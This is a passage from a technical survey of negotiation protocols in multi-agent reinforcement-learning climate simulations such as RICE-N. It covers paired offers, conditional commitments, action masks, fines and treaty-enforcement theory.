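Protocols also differ in how long a commitment lasts. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, built games partly from position papers for a climate negotiation exercise. Players take turns choosing a partner and making an offer, every accepted commitment is permanent, and payoffs come only at the end. The order of deals is very important because each one limits what a player can offer next. In RICE-N, Zhang and colleagues let agreements lapse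 after one five-year step, so a region risks less by accepting but cannot make a promise that lasts longer than five years.

### Offers between pairs of regions in RICE-N

At the start of each step, every region sends every other region an offer with two mitigation rates, one it promises to meet and one it requests from the recipient. With 27 regions, there are 27 × 26 = 702 offers. Each region then accepts or rejects each of the 26 offers it received. The proposer counts as having accepted its own offer, so the recipient's acceptance binds both regions.

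A region can have many agreements, and as Rawat summarises the 2025 rule, it must meet the highest rate it has agreed to. Suppose A promises B a rate of 0.4 and requests 0.5, while C promises A 0.6 and requests 0.7. If B accepts A's offer and A accepts C's, A has agreed to both 0.4 and 0.7, so it must cut by at least 0.7. B must cut by at least 0.5 and C by at least 0.6.

Under this rule, a region that has accepted one demanding deal can accept any number of milder ones without taking on any further obligation, which should help agreements spread. But the rule also makes some promises worthless. Once A's deal with C binds A to 0.7, B gains nothing from A's promise of 0.4.

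The weakness appears once the simple game has three identical countries. Without a deal, each gets 0.595. If all three cut by 0.9, each gets 0.703. Suppose A and B have agreed on 0.9. C can join on the same terms and get 0.703, or reject every offer, stay at 0.3 and get 0.811. If C refuses, A and B remain bound to each other for the rest of the step and each get 0.595, the same as with no agreement. They can refuse to repeat the deal in the next step, but they could not make their original offers to each other depend on C joining.

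Larger agreements would avoid this problem, but Zhang and colleagues note that acceptance becomes less likely as the number of parties grows. If each region independently accepted with a probability of 80 percent, an offer that needed all 26 other regions to accept would succeed about three times in a thousand.

### The Danish yearly cycle

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues took the idea of paired offers from RICE-N and gave each simulated year three stages:

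1. In the proposal stage, each country sends every other country a promise and a request, both about effort on methane. Each can be 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are nine possible offers to each partner.
2. In the evaluation stage, each country accepts or rejects the offers it has received.
3. In the climate stage, each country chooses its actual climate measures, and the simulator pays out the rewards.

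Agents receive no reward in the first two stages. As in RICE-N, a country with several agreements must meet the most demanding one. Four countries make 12 offers a year, and a 70-year run takes 210 steps.

Every agent sees all proposals, acceptances and commitments, including those between other countries. Each agent's neural network also has a memory of earlier steps, so in principle it could learn to treat countries that broke their word differently.

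The agreements cover much less than the agents control. A country can honour a promise of full effort on methane while reducing its effort on energy, and the rules do not allow any partner to object. An agreement can also require nothing, since an offer that promises 0 and requests 0 is valid. The number of accepted offers is therefore a poor measure of how much the countries have agreed to do.

### Commitments that depend on everyone else

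Heitzig and colleagues entered the RICE-N competition with a protocol that replaces paired offers with conditional commitment functions. Each country submits a function that sets how much it will do for each level of effort by the rest of the world. For example, a country might commit to a mitigation rate of at least 0.2 if the world average reaches 0.3, and at least 0.4 if the average reaches 0.4. Countries do not accept or reject proposals, because the simulator finds the largest combination of cuts in which every country's condition holds and makes it binding.

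We can find that combination by starting with everyone's highest offer, lowering any offer whose condition fails, and repeating until nothing changes. In the two-country game, if both countries submit (0.6, 0.6), each commits to a rate of at least 0.6 if the average is at least 0.6. When both are at 0.6, the average is also 0.6, so both conditions hold and both countries are bound to the best joint rate.

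Neither country can then gain by changing its submission alone. If B withdraws its offer, A's condition fails and both return to 0.3, which leaves B worse off. If B offers less than A by submitting (0.5, 0.5), the average would be 0.55, too low for A. A's commitment then lapses, the average falls below B's own condition, and the deal collapses again. Offering more than 0.6 would only cost B money.

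With two countries, a paired offer of 0.6 for 0.6 has the same effect as a commitment conditional on the average. With three countries, A, B and C, the effects differ. If each country commits to 0.9 on condition that the average is 0.9, C's refusal also releases A and B from their commitments. C therefore does better to join, since it would get 0.811 by joining and 0.595 by refusing.

Heitzig and colleagues suggest that governments could do this through ordinary legislation. They borrow the idea from a compact among US states, in which each state commits to an electoral reform that takes effect once enough others have joined. In their example, country A passes a law to cut one tonne of carbon for every two tonnes cut worldwide, up to 10 billion tonnes a year. B, C and D each pass a law to cut 8 billion tonnes if the world total reaches 30 billion. Together these cuts make 34 billion tonnes,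 so all four laws take effect without a treaty. If D repealed its law, the total would fall below the threshold to 26 billion, so B and C would no longer be bound and A would have nothing to match. Some treaty models assume that one exit destroys the whole agreement. Here the countries write that threat into law, but it deters exit only if the laws are really binding.

Many other submissions are also stable. If both countries submit (0.4, 0.4), each gets 0.736, less than the 0.748 available at 0.6, but neither can raise the other's rate by changing its own offer. In *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, Heitzig (2025) proves that any outcome that leaves every country at least as well off as no deal can be a Nash equilibrium of this protocol.

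Heitzig's main theorem narrows this down to strong Nash equilibria, in which no group of countries can change their submissions together in a way that all of them prefer. The pair at 0.4 does not qualify, because both would rather move to 0.6. The theorem states that the outcomes of strong Nash equilibria are exactly the core of the game, which is the set of outcomes where no group could make all its members better off by acting on its own while everyone outside the group does only what they would do without a deal.

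The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Each country has a no-deal level of effort that is best for it whatever the others do.
- Above that level, it prefers to do less itself and is never harmed when others do more.
- Its commitment can only rise, never fall, as others do more.
- All commitments bind.

Even then, the core may be empty, in which case no strong equilibrium exists. Heitzig proves that it is not empty when costs and benefits are separate and each extra unit of effort brings at least as much benefit as the one before. The two-country game meets these conditions. The steep Danish damage curve does not, because each further cut brings less benefit than the last. Countries outside a deal might then relax their own efforts, which cannot happen under the theorem's conditions. The core may still be non-empty with this curve, but Heitzig's proof does not cover that case.

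A core can contain many outcomes. In the two-country game, the outcome with A at 0.55 and B at 0.66 is also in the core, with payoffs of about 0.767 for A and 0.727 for B. The theorem does not determine which country gets the better deal.

The core also doesn't always contain the outcome with the highest total welfare. Heitzig gives an example with three countries whose damages and costs differ. Under its formulas, the plan with the highest total welfare requires the country with the cheapest cuts to cut so much that its welfare falls from 5.5 to 0. Heitzig writes that an ordinary Nash equilibrium could still sustain this plan, but under these formulas it could not, because that country would be better off with no deal. The other two countries would together gain about 27, which is far more than enough to compensate it if they had a way to pay.

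### What countries can put in an offer

| | RICE-N paired offers | Danish yearly cycle | Conditional commitments in RICE-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the offer | mitigation rates | methane effort | mitigation, consumption and tariffs |
| Offer depends on | one partner | one partner | the world average |
| Next chance for a counter-offer | five years later | one year later | five years later |
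| Side payments | no | no | no |

These agents have one round of talks before they act, whereas diplomats can reply to an offer within hours. Zhang and colleagues allow for counter-proposals in their general account of negotiation, but not in their bilateral protocol. Paired offers still let a country request something specific. The Paris Agreement works differently. The working paper *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* models it as a game in which each party states only its own contribution, and then all the parties accept or reject the whole set.

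Packages of commitments matter when countries want different things. At the G7 summit in Bonn in 1978, governments traded promises on oil, tariffs, trade and economic growth, after making at least 22 demands of one another. Heitzig reconstructs the result with eight commitments, two of them unconditional. The other six form a ring. The United States would act on oil if France cut tariffs, France would cut tariffs if Germany raised its growth, Germany would do so if Britain cut tariffs, and so on through Japan and Canada back to the United States. In this reconstruction, paired offers would have failed because no two countries could have settled their part alone, but conditional commitments produce the whole package at once. Heitzig cannot test whether the package was a strong equilibrium without guessing what each government wanted.

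Side payments would solve the problem of the country with cheap cuts. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do, and any other agent can veto it. In the two-country game with only the rates 0.3 and 0.6, the countries could agree that a country choosing 0.3 pays 0.03 to one choosing 0.6. Each country would then do best by choosing 0.6, whatever the other does. A country that drops to 0.3 alone would get 0.745 instead of 0.775, which is less than the 0.748 it gets by staying at 0.6. Its partner would get 0.724, which is more than it would get by also dropping to 0.3.

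Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats maximises the total reward. However, the proposer keeps the entire gain, and everyone else ends up exactly as well off as without the contract. In a climate simulation, whichever region had the right to propose could take all the benefit of a global agreement. Heitzig's general theory can also include payments, as another kind of contribution, but the version for RICE-N does not.

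### Why good offers are hard to learn

In the two-country game, each agent gains little from learning to make or accept a good offer until the other has learned its part. Moving from no deal to 0.6 for 0.6 raises each country's payoff by 0.027. If B accepts this offer with probability q, A gains 0.027q on average from making it. If A makes it with probability p, B gains 0.027p on average from being willing to accept. When B accepts one such offer in a hundred, A's average gain is only 0.00027, which is hard to detect among the random variations in reward during training.

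Untrained agents accept some offers, which can make matters worse. Suppose B starts by accepting half of all offers at random. A then gains 0.0135 on average from promising 0.6 and requesting 0.6. If A instead promises nothing and requests 0.9, it gains 0.108 whenever B accepts, or 0.054 on average, so A should learn to make the greedy offer. B loses 0.108 each time it accepts one, so B should learn to refuse. After that, A may gain nothing from fair offers either, unless B has seen enough of them to distinguish them from greedy ones. The Danish environment adds further delay, because an accepted offer affects rewards only in the climate stage, and much of the benefit arrives years later as reduced damage, mixed with the effects of other countries' actions.

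The learners that Heitzig and colleagues trained on the two-country game failed to reach 0.6. Their final joint payoff was about 1.47, roughly halfway between no deal and the best joint outcome. The team reported mixed results in the full RICE-N simulation and chose not to use them as evidence for the protocol.

Sometimes their agents cut too much. If both countries submit (0.9, 0.9), the protocol binds them to 0.9, and each gets 0.721, the same as with no deal. To get back to 0.6 safely, a country must first add the lower offer and then remove the higher one. The agent gets no immediate reward for the first step, because the protocol still selects the larger cuts. Heitzig and colleagues let countries rank their offers to fix this, which helped somewhat with few players. With many players, one country's poor ranking could still push everyone's cuts too high, so they added a voting rule.

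The team also tried making the agents temporarily altruistic. Early in training, each agent's reward was close to the average for all countries, but for the last third it depended only on the agent's own country. They hoped the agents would find the best joint outcome and then stay near it, but final rewards did not improve significantly.

A different way of learning does much better under the same kind of protocol. In Heitzig's simulations, countries take turns looking at everyone else's commitments, choosing the outcome they like best among those on offer, and submitting a counter-offer based on it. In nearly all of 100 runs with three countries, they came close to the core within 30 simulated years. These countries know their own payoffs and can work out the result of each possible submission, whereas the reinforcement learners have to discover the results by trial and error. The poor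 result on the two-country game is therefore better evidence about the learners than about the protocol. Similarly, when one protocol outperforms another in a MARL simulation, it may only be because the first is easier to learn.

Oechssler's protocol has each player submit two conditional statements in every round, so that one can protect the current agreement while the other proposes something better. With a single statement, players can get stuck at a mediocre agreement because they risk losing it by asking for more. Oechssler proves that players who respond cautiously to the previous round eventually reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, and cites an experiment in which a mechanism of this type worked with groups of 15 people.

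Another approach changes the learning algorithm. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) use a protocol in which each agent proposes its own action, everyone sees all the proposals, and the plan binds only if all agents commit to it. Unlike ordinary learners such as PPO, their method calculates how a small change in a proposal would alter the others' probability of committing, and adjusts the proposal accordingly. This lets an agent move towards an acceptable offer before anyone has accepted one. The method outperformed several others, including independent learners, in a range of small cooperation games, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it on a climate simulation. The calculation requires access to the other agents' policies or a good estimate of them, which rival governments would be unlikely to provide.

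## When the simulator forces agents to keep their word

In the standard version of RICE-N, a region cannot break an agreement. Once it has a deal, the simulator uses an action mask to remove every choice that would violate the terms. Programmers often use masks in reinforcement learning to rule out impossible actions, such as illegal chess moves. In RICE-N, the mask serves as a substitute for an international authority that can enforce treaties, since no such authority exists for real governments.

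### How a mask works

RICE-N divides the mitigation rate into ten levels, from 0 to 0.9. At each step, the agent's policy assigns a probability to each level, and the simulator draws a level from those probabilities. Suppose a policy gives level 0 a 91 percent probability and each of the other nine levels 1 percent, and the region has agreed to a rate of at least 0.7. The mask sets the probability of every level below 0.7 to zero and scales up the rest. The region then chooses 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability, which raises its average mitigation rate from 0.045 without the mask to 0.8.

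The mask prevents an agent from ever breaking a promise, so the agent cannot learn whether keeping one is worthwhile. If a researcher removed the mask after training, the region in the example would immediately return to mitigating almost nothing.

Other kinds of agreement leave that decision to the agent. In the two-country game, suppose A and B have agreed on a rate of 0.6 each, and A is considering a return to 0.3:

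- If a mask makes the agreement unbreakable, A stays at 0.6 and gets 0.748.
- If breaking the agreement is possible but costly, A compares the cost with the 0.027 it would gain. A fine of 0.05 keeps A at 0.6, but a fine of 0.01 does not.
- If B can only observe what A does, A gets 0.775 at once, and any cost has to come from B's reaction. If B also goes back to 0.3, A gets 0.721 in every later round instead of 0.748, so a single round of retaliation cancels its gain.

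With a mask, A's only real decision is whether to enter the agreement. A simulation with masks can therefore show which binding treaties countries would sign, if the agents have learned to tell good offers from bad ones.

### Less warming and lower rewards

When Zhang and colleagues introduced RICE-N in 2022, they reported that the world warmed less when agents could negotiate in pairs than when they could not. *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation Through AI* (Marjou, Braud and Fromentoux, 2023) repeated the comparison and also compared the agents' rewards. It used all 27 regions and trained the agents from scratch five times for each test. Each training lasted 40,000 episodes, each a full simulated century.

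| | Without negotiation | With negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Warming (degrees) | 5.8 ± 0.2 | 3.0 ± 0.3 |
| Total reward of all regions | 165.5 ± 0.5 | 152.9 ± 3.4 |

Negotiation nearly halved the warming but lowered the total reward by about 8 percent. No region gained. Two came out even and the other 25 lost, one of them by 27 percent. Marjou and colleagues also varied the growth of population and technology by 10 percent in either direction, and the regions still earned less with negotiation than without it.

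This is odd behaviour for agents trained only to raise their own rewards. In the two-country game, a deal at 0.6 is attractive because it leaves both countries better off. The RICE-N regions kept making agreements that left them worse off, even though they could reject every offer and promise nothing. Free-riding can't explain this, because it leads to too little mitigation rather than too much. Impatience doesn't explain the loss either, because the totals in the table weight every step of the century equally.

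Marjou and colleagues point out that negotiation hardly changed the regions' ranking by reward, and suggest that this would encourage regions to take part. But an agent's reward doesn't depend on its rank. They acknowledge that what leads the agents to accept lower rewards "remains to be identified".

Mitigation may explain only part of the loss. In the same runs, the savings rate rose about fivefold, which leaves less to consume, and exports fell almost to zero. Marjou and colleagues could not explain the fall in exports.

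### How random choices produce deep cuts

Renting and colleagues found that the bilateral protocol released with RICE-N performed better after one episode of training than after extensive training. Agents have learned almost nothing after one episode, so skilful bargaining cannot explain the protocol's apparent success.

They attribute this to the mask and the rule that a region must meet the highest rate it has agreed to. An untrained region accepts offers more or less at random, and once it accepts a single demanding offer, the mask forces it to comply.

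We can estimate how often this happens. Each of the 27 regions sends 26 offers and receives 26, so 52 offers could bind it. (Renting and colleagues put the number at 54, which makes little difference.) Suppose that each offer names one of the ten levels at random for the region, and that recipients accept half of all offers. The chance that a particular offer binds the region to the top level is then 1/10 × 1/2, or 0.05. The chance that at least one of the 52 does so is

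1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

Agents that choose at random would impose the maximum mitigation rate on a typical region 93 percent of the time. With four countries, only six offers could bind each one, and the figure falls to 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The difference comes entirely from the number of offers, not from the costs or benefits of mitigation.

The effect also fades slowly as regions become more selective:

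| Share of offers that recipients accept | Chance of the top level, 27 regions | Chance of the top level, 4 countries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 93 percent | 26 percent |
| 10 percent | 41 percent | 6 percent |
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 0.6 percent |

Agents should eventually learn to refuse costly offers, but the highest-rate rule makes this difficult. Refusing a top-level offer benefits a region only if none of the other 51 offers binds it to the same level. If the region has an even chance of accepting each offer, this happens about 7 percent of the time. Otherwise, refusing changes nothing, so the agent gets little evidence that refusing helps.

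This may be why the agents trained by Marjou and colleagues still accepted costly deals after 40,000 episodes. But the arithmetic describes agents at the start of training, so it cannot show what they do at the end. Marjou and colleagues also got much the same results with 10,000 episodes as with 40,000, so if their agents were still learning to refuse, they were learning very slowly.

A direct test would compare trained agents with agents that choose at random under the same protocol. If the random agents cut emissions just as much, the simulator's rules explain the cuts. The result after one episode comes close to this test and favours Renting and colleagues' explanation.

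For their competition entry, Renting and colleagues designed a protocol in which regions form clubs with a minimum mitigation rate. Warming reached 4.43 degrees without any protocol and 2.09 degrees when the simulator held club members to their commitments. The team also tested a version in which regions could defect from their club's minimum. Warming then reached 3.20 degrees, so the option to defect removed nearly half of the protocol's effect.

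The other half may not be voluntary cooperation, because an agent that has not yet learned when to defect will sometimes keep a costly commitment by chance. Comparing results between teams is also risky. Without negotiation, simulated warming in RICE-N was 4.43 degrees in this team's runs and 5.8 degrees in Marjou and colleagues' runs.

### A competition that untrained agents could win

Renting and colleagues put their discovery to use in AI for Global Climate Cooperation, the competition built around RICE-N. The organisers had high hopes for it. In their announcement, Salesforce and Mila planned to turn its findings into a brief for leading policymakers. Teams could enter three tracks:

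- Track 1 ranked protocols purely by their climate and economic results.
- Track 2 combined those results with the opinion of a jury, whose members came from fields such as law, economics and environmental science. They considered whether a protocol was effective, simple, feasible, ethical and fair.
- Track 3 invited criticisms of the simulator and suggestions for improving it.

The organisers combined the climate and economic indices into one score, the area under the Pareto frontier. Each result is a point on a chart with one index on each axis, and it covers the rectangle between that point and the origin. A team's score is the total area its rectangles cover, counting any overlap once.

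The results published by Team Ravenclaw, which came second in Track 1, show how this works. Its best result had a climate index of 0.80 and an economic index of 0.89, which covers an area of 0.712. Another result, with indices of 0.81 and 0.33, adds a strip 0.01 wide and 0.33 high, or 0.0033. The total is 0.7153, which matches the score in the *AI For Global Climate Cooperation 2023 Competition Proceedings*. The first result came from negotiating mitigation and savings in pairs. The second came from the team's own method, which sorted regions into groups, and added only the strip.

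Neither index measures the agents' rewards. In the fixed-action runs by Renting and colleagues, the highest reward came at a climate index of 0.33 and an economic index of 0.6, which cover an area of only about 0.2. The organisers thus asked teams to train agents to maximise reward but judged them on the indices, so better training could easily lower a team's score.

Renting and colleagues, competing as Below Sea Level, entered three versions of the bilateral protocol in Track 1 and trained each for a single episode. Regions negotiated over mitigation in one version, savings in another, and both in the third. The masks that forced regions to mitigate could also force them to save, and high savings raise future output and therefore the economic index. The team won with a score of 0.9169. Heitzig and colleagues, whose conditional commitments have much stronger theoretical support, came last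 of the six teams with 0.4751.

The winners described their protocols as essentially untrained and "not in the spirit of the competition". They justified the entry by noting that the organisers had described Track 1 as purely a contest to optimise the scores. In the instructions for the code, Zhang and colleagues also explained that teams could submit a policy saved earlier in training instead of the final one.

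The organisers' summary of the competition reported that the best submission avoided 99 percent of the potential temperature increase and kept 90 percent of economic production. It did not name the submission, but this was probably one of Below Sea Level's three Track 1 protocols, since the same team's winning Track 2 club protocol avoided only about half of the warming and Team Ravenclaw's best climate index was 0.81. If it was a Track 1 protocol, the competition's best reported results came from agents that had barely begun to learn.

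### What the designers intended

Zhang and colleagues, who designed RICE-N, wrote in 2022 that no central authority can make countries keep climate agreements, and they called full masking "less realistic". They also proposed versions without binding commitments. In the mildest, agents only observe what others have agreed to. Other versions rely on punishment, reputation or a mixture of methods. The team offered masks as one way to represent an agreement, although the bilateral protocol that most people tried first used them.

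Theorists also commonly assume, as a simplification, that agreements bind. Heitzig's theorem about conditional commitments, for example, depends on this assumption. Making it lets researchers ask what countries would agree to before asking whether they would comply.

Renting and colleagues object that nobody can force a state to honour its agreements. They would leave harmful actions available and have other states make those actions unattractive. A researcher who only wants to know which treaties countries would sign could reasonably set this objection aside, but random acceptance is a problem even for that researcher. If regions sign treaties at random and the mask then forces them to comply, the resulting cuts are no evidence of what a self-interested government would sign.

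It is unclear how far the 2025 version of RICE-N avoids this problem. It keeps the highest-rate rule, so one careless acceptance can still determine how much a region has to cut its emissions. Rawat does not mention masks when summarising the rule, and neither do Zhang and colleagues in the 2025 abstract. If masks still enforce the commitments, the 2025 results need the same comparison with agents that choose at random.

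## Fines for breaking an agreement

A simulator can enforce agreements with fines instead of an action mask. In the two-country game, any fine above 0.027 holds a country to an agreed mitigation rate of 0.6.

More ambitious agreements need larger fines. A country that drops from an agreed rate m to 0.3 saves 0.3(m² − 0.09) in mitigation costs and suffers 0.18(m − 0.3) in extra damage. Its net gain is

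0.3(m − 0.3)²

which comes to 0.003 for an agreement at 0.4, 0.012 at 0.5 and 0.027 at 0.6. A weak fine can therefore still support a modest agreement. A fine of 0.01, for example, can hold the countries to 0.48, and at that rate each country already gets about 85 percent of the gain from the full deal.

A fine larger than necessary should make no difference, because both countries keep to 0.6 and neither pays anything, whether the fine is 0.03 or 3. But in the Danish experiment of October 2026, the largest fine seemed to make countries promise less.

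### Four identical countries without fines

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues simulated four identical countries from 2016 to 2085. The countries made paired offers about methane every year. In any year when a country's methane effort fell below the highest level it had agreed to, the simulator deducted a fixed fine from its reward. The fine did not depend on the size of the shortfall, and the other countries received none of it.

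The team trained the agents three times under each setting. It then tested them with "greedy" policies, under which each agent always took its most probable action instead of drawing one at random, as in training.

Two fixed policies served as benchmarks. Under "equal effort", every country takes the same climate measures every year. "Unilateral deviation" is the same except that one country cuts its mitigation effort by about a third, judging by its share of the total.

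The table shows the results without fines, at three levels of climate damage. Rewards are negative, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Damage | Collective reward, learned policies | Collective reward, equal effort | Gain for a lone deviator | Loss for each other country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −50.15 to −50.12 | −49.60 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Medium | −89.50 to −88.15 | −87.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
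| High | −210.33 to −206.01 | −190.83 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The learned policies did worse than equal effort at every damage level, by about 1 percent at low damage and 8 to 10 percent at high damage. A country that deviated alone always gained a little at the others' expense, which is the free-riding incentive the experiment needed. The countries also divided the work very unevenly, although they were identical.

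At medium damage, even the countries that did least were worse off than under equal effort. The best reward any country got in any of the three runs was −21.94, compared with −21.78 for each country under equal effort. Agreements without a fine did not solve this problem.

### What the fines changed

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues tested three sizes of fine at medium damage. The collective rewards below exclude the fines. "Average promise" is the average methane effort, from 0 to 1, in the agreements a country entered.

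| Fine | Collective reward | Peak warming (degrees) | Commitments broken | Average promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.539 to 1.560 | – | – |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.470 to 1.483 | 5 to 15 of 69 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.467 to 1.473 | none | 0.19 to 0.83 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.467 to 1.476 | none | 0.00 to 0.32 |

Even the low fine made a clear difference. All three runs with it had a better collective reward than any run without it, and peak warming was 0.06 to 0.09 degrees lower.

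The low fine was only about 0.01 per violation, judging by the 0.05 to 0.15 that countries paid in total for 5 to 15 violations. That was probably still more than a country gained from a violation. The lone deviator in the benchmark gained 0.09 over 70 years, or about 0.0013 a year, although a country that dropped from full methane effort to none might gain more in that year. The remaining violations may therefore be mistakes that reduced the reward too little for training to remove them. The country that paid the most lost 0.08 in fines, against a total reward of around −21.

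With low and medium fines, the countries did better than the equal-effort benchmark of −87.12, so equal effort is not the best they could do together. In the two-country game, by contrast, the rate of 0.6 was the best joint choice. The equal-effort benchmark fixes the same measures for all 70 years, whereas a learned policy can change them from year to year and put more effort into whichever kind of mitigation works best. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues did not calculate the best joint plan, so we cannot tell how much of the possible gain the countries achieved with fines.

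It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the agreements. Under the medium fine, at least one country had only three accepted proposals in 70 years, yet all three runs had good collective rewards. The published results show how the countries divided their total mitigation effort, but not how much of it went into methane, the only thing the agreements covered.

### Did the high fine discourage agreement?

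Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between enforcement and participation, because a high fine leads countries to avoid ambitious commitments and so reduces their collective reward.

Ambition is much lower under the high fine than under the medium one. One country's promises averaged 0.83 under the medium fine, while no country's averaged more than 0.32 under the high fine. But the two ranges of averages overlap, and each combines four countries and three runs, so they do not show how a typical country behaved.

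The evidence that the high fine did harm is weaker. Agents promised less under the high fine than under the medium one, but peak warming was almost the same. The best run under the high fine also had a collective reward within the range for the low fine.

Most of the loss may come from a single country in a single run. Under the high fine, the worst-off country got −23.72 and no country got more than −21.28, so the collective reward in the worst-off country's run was at most −23.72 − 3 × 21.28, or −87.56. If this was also the run with the lowest collective reward, −88.53, the other three countries averaged −21.60, which is within the range for the medium fine. Since all four countries faced the same temperatures and costs, the worst-off country must have spent more than the others on climate measures or got less protection from adaptation.

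A fully rational country would have no reason to promise less under the high fine. It knows what it has agreed to when it sets its methane effort, and nothing prevents it from complying, so it can always avoid the fine. Raising a fine can affect such a country while breaking an agreement is still profitable, because the country may stop making promises it never intended to keep. But the medium fine had already ended all violations, so raising it further should have changed nothing.

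### Accidental violations during training

These agents are not fully rational. During training they make some choices at random, which researchers call exploration. When a random choice sometimes breaks an agreement they would normally keep, the simulator still fines them.

A high fine can make a good agreement unattractive if countries sometimes break it by accident. Suppose each country in the two-country game does so in 5 percent of rounds. A fine of 0.05 then costs each country an average of 0.0025 per round, much less than the 0.027 it gains from the agreement. A fine of 1 costs it an average of 0.05 per round, so it would be better off without the agreement.

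Ambitious promises are also the easiest to break by accident. An agent that picks one of the three levels of methane effort at random breaks a promise of full effort two-thirds of the time and a promise of half effort a third of the time, but cannot break a promise to do nothing. Exploration should therefore push agents towards modest promises rather than away from agreements altogether. The results are consistent with this, since at least one country under the high fine still had 117 accepted proposals.

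An agent can also avoid the fine, whatever it has promised, by always making full effort on methane. If some agents learned to do this, it would explain why warming stayed low under the high fine even though countries promised so little.

Learning agents do guard against their own exploration in another setting. In *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026) trained PPO agents to decide which of 51 power-plant units to run each hour. The agents kept about twice as many units running as necessary. During training, random choices sometimes switched off a needed unit, and the penalty for failing to meet demand was far higher than the cost of running a spare one. Spare units therefore made sense during training but were wasteful afterwards, when the agents no longer acted at random.

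To test this explanation, Pramita and O'Sullivan took a policy that ran few spare units and trained it further while randomly reversing some of its decisions. It ran 15.0 units on average without the reversals, and between 17.0 and 19.1 when they reversed 2 to 20 percent of decisions. Randomness did not explain everything, because one group of agents ended training with little randomness and still ran 26 to 27 units, where the explanation predicted 18 or 19.

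Penalties can also stop an agent from learning the behaviour that would avoid them. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) had PPO agents search for an invisible path across a grid and added a small penalty for each step off the path. The penalty did not change the best policy, since an agent that followed the path would never incur it. Agents with a memory succeeded in 14 to 20 percent of attempts without the penalty but never succeeded with it, because they learned to stay on squares known to be safe.

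In the Danish environment, a country can avoid fines by promising nothing. A different task had no equivalent safe option, and the same kind of penalty caused no such collapse there.

Neither study involved negotiation, so they show only that exploration could explain the retreat from ambitious promises. A direct test would charge the fine only when an agent's most probable action breaks an agreement, so that accidental violations caused by exploration are not fined. Another would replace the fine with an action mask, which makes violations impossible. If countries still promised little with a mask, exploration could not be the reason.

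Heitzig and colleagues point out that real governments can also violate agreements unintentionally, when domestic politics or civil unrest prevents them from carrying out an agreement they made in good faith. A government that doubts it can deliver has good reason to promise less when the fine is high. But in the simulation, the risk of failure depends on how much the learning algorithm explores, not on politics or unrest. The simulation therefore cannot show what fine would be too high for real governments.

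### The trade-off in treaty theory

Economists who study treaties describe a similar trade-off. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty must attract broad participation, get its members to comply, and require large cuts, all at once, but that progress on one of these tends to make the others harder. Adding penalties, for example, "may make parties want to water down the agreement" to avoid ever facing those penalties.

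Despite the similarity to the Danish result, the difficulty in Barrett's theory comes from the countries that have to do the punishing. In the game with three identical countries, each gets 0.703 if all cut by 0.9 and 0.595 without a deal. Suppose A and B threaten to go back to 0.3 if C leaves and does the same. The threat would be enough to keep C in the agreement if C believed it. But if C did leave, A and B could do better by making a new deal at 0.6, which gives each of them 0.622. Carrying out the threat would leave each of them 0.027 worse off than the new deal, so C has reason to doubt that they would do it.

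With four countries, each of the remaining three would lose 0.108 by carrying out the same threat. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) proves a general version of this result for a simpler game. When countries can renegotiate, they can sustain full cooperation only if there are few enough of them, and the maximum number is lower when the total gains from cooperation are larger. Large punishments fail because they are not credible. In the Danish environment, every fine is credible because the simulator imposes it automatically and without any loss to the other countries.

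Barrett also separates compliance from participation. The most harmful thing a member can do is behave as if it had never joined, so a credible punishment large enough to stop countries from leaving is also large enough to stop them from cheating. The Danish fine, by contrast, punishes a country that promises full effort and makes only half, but not a country that promises nothing and does nothing. Even a perfectly enforced fine does not prevent free-riding, because a country can always avoid it by staying out.

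This is why a high rate of compliance is weak evidence that an agreement works. Barrett describes a dispute among scholars over why countries nearly always comply with their treaties. Chayes and Chayes credit a general norm of keeping agreements and consider sanctions largely unnecessary. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply that compliance is high because most treaties require little that countries would not do anyway. The high fine in the Danish experiment is a clear example of compliance without ambition, since nobody broke a commitment but every country's promises averaged less than a third of full effort.

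Data on real treaties do not clearly support the idea that enforcement drives countries away. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* examined more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries joined treaties with more specific obligations, but provisions for monitoring and enforcement had no such effect. Treaties that offered assistance attracted more members. However, these results may be poor evidence about the effect of a large, automatic fine, because the enforcement provisions in real treaties are often weak.

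### Who would levy the fine?

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 shows how weak such a provision can be. Under rules agreed in 2001, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much between 2008 and 2012 had to cut an additional 130 tonnes in the next period. But the additional cut counted against a new limit that the country itself had to approve. As Barrett explains, the country could insist on a limit high enough to cancel out the penalty, or miss the next target too and carry the penalty forward indefinitely. The rules were not legally binding either.

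A central authority could solve this problem, but Heitzig and colleagues doubt that countries would trust one, and ask where it would get its power. It would also need reliable information. The Danish simulator has exact data on how much effort each country makes on methane, whereas a real authority would have to estimate this from imperfect measurements and national reports.

Alternatively, the other members can punish the country that breaks the agreement. Barrett gives an example from the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled that they broke its rules. The ruling allowed the European Union to retaliate, and it prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state both parties hoped to win in the 2004 presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs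 shortly before the European ones were due to take effect.

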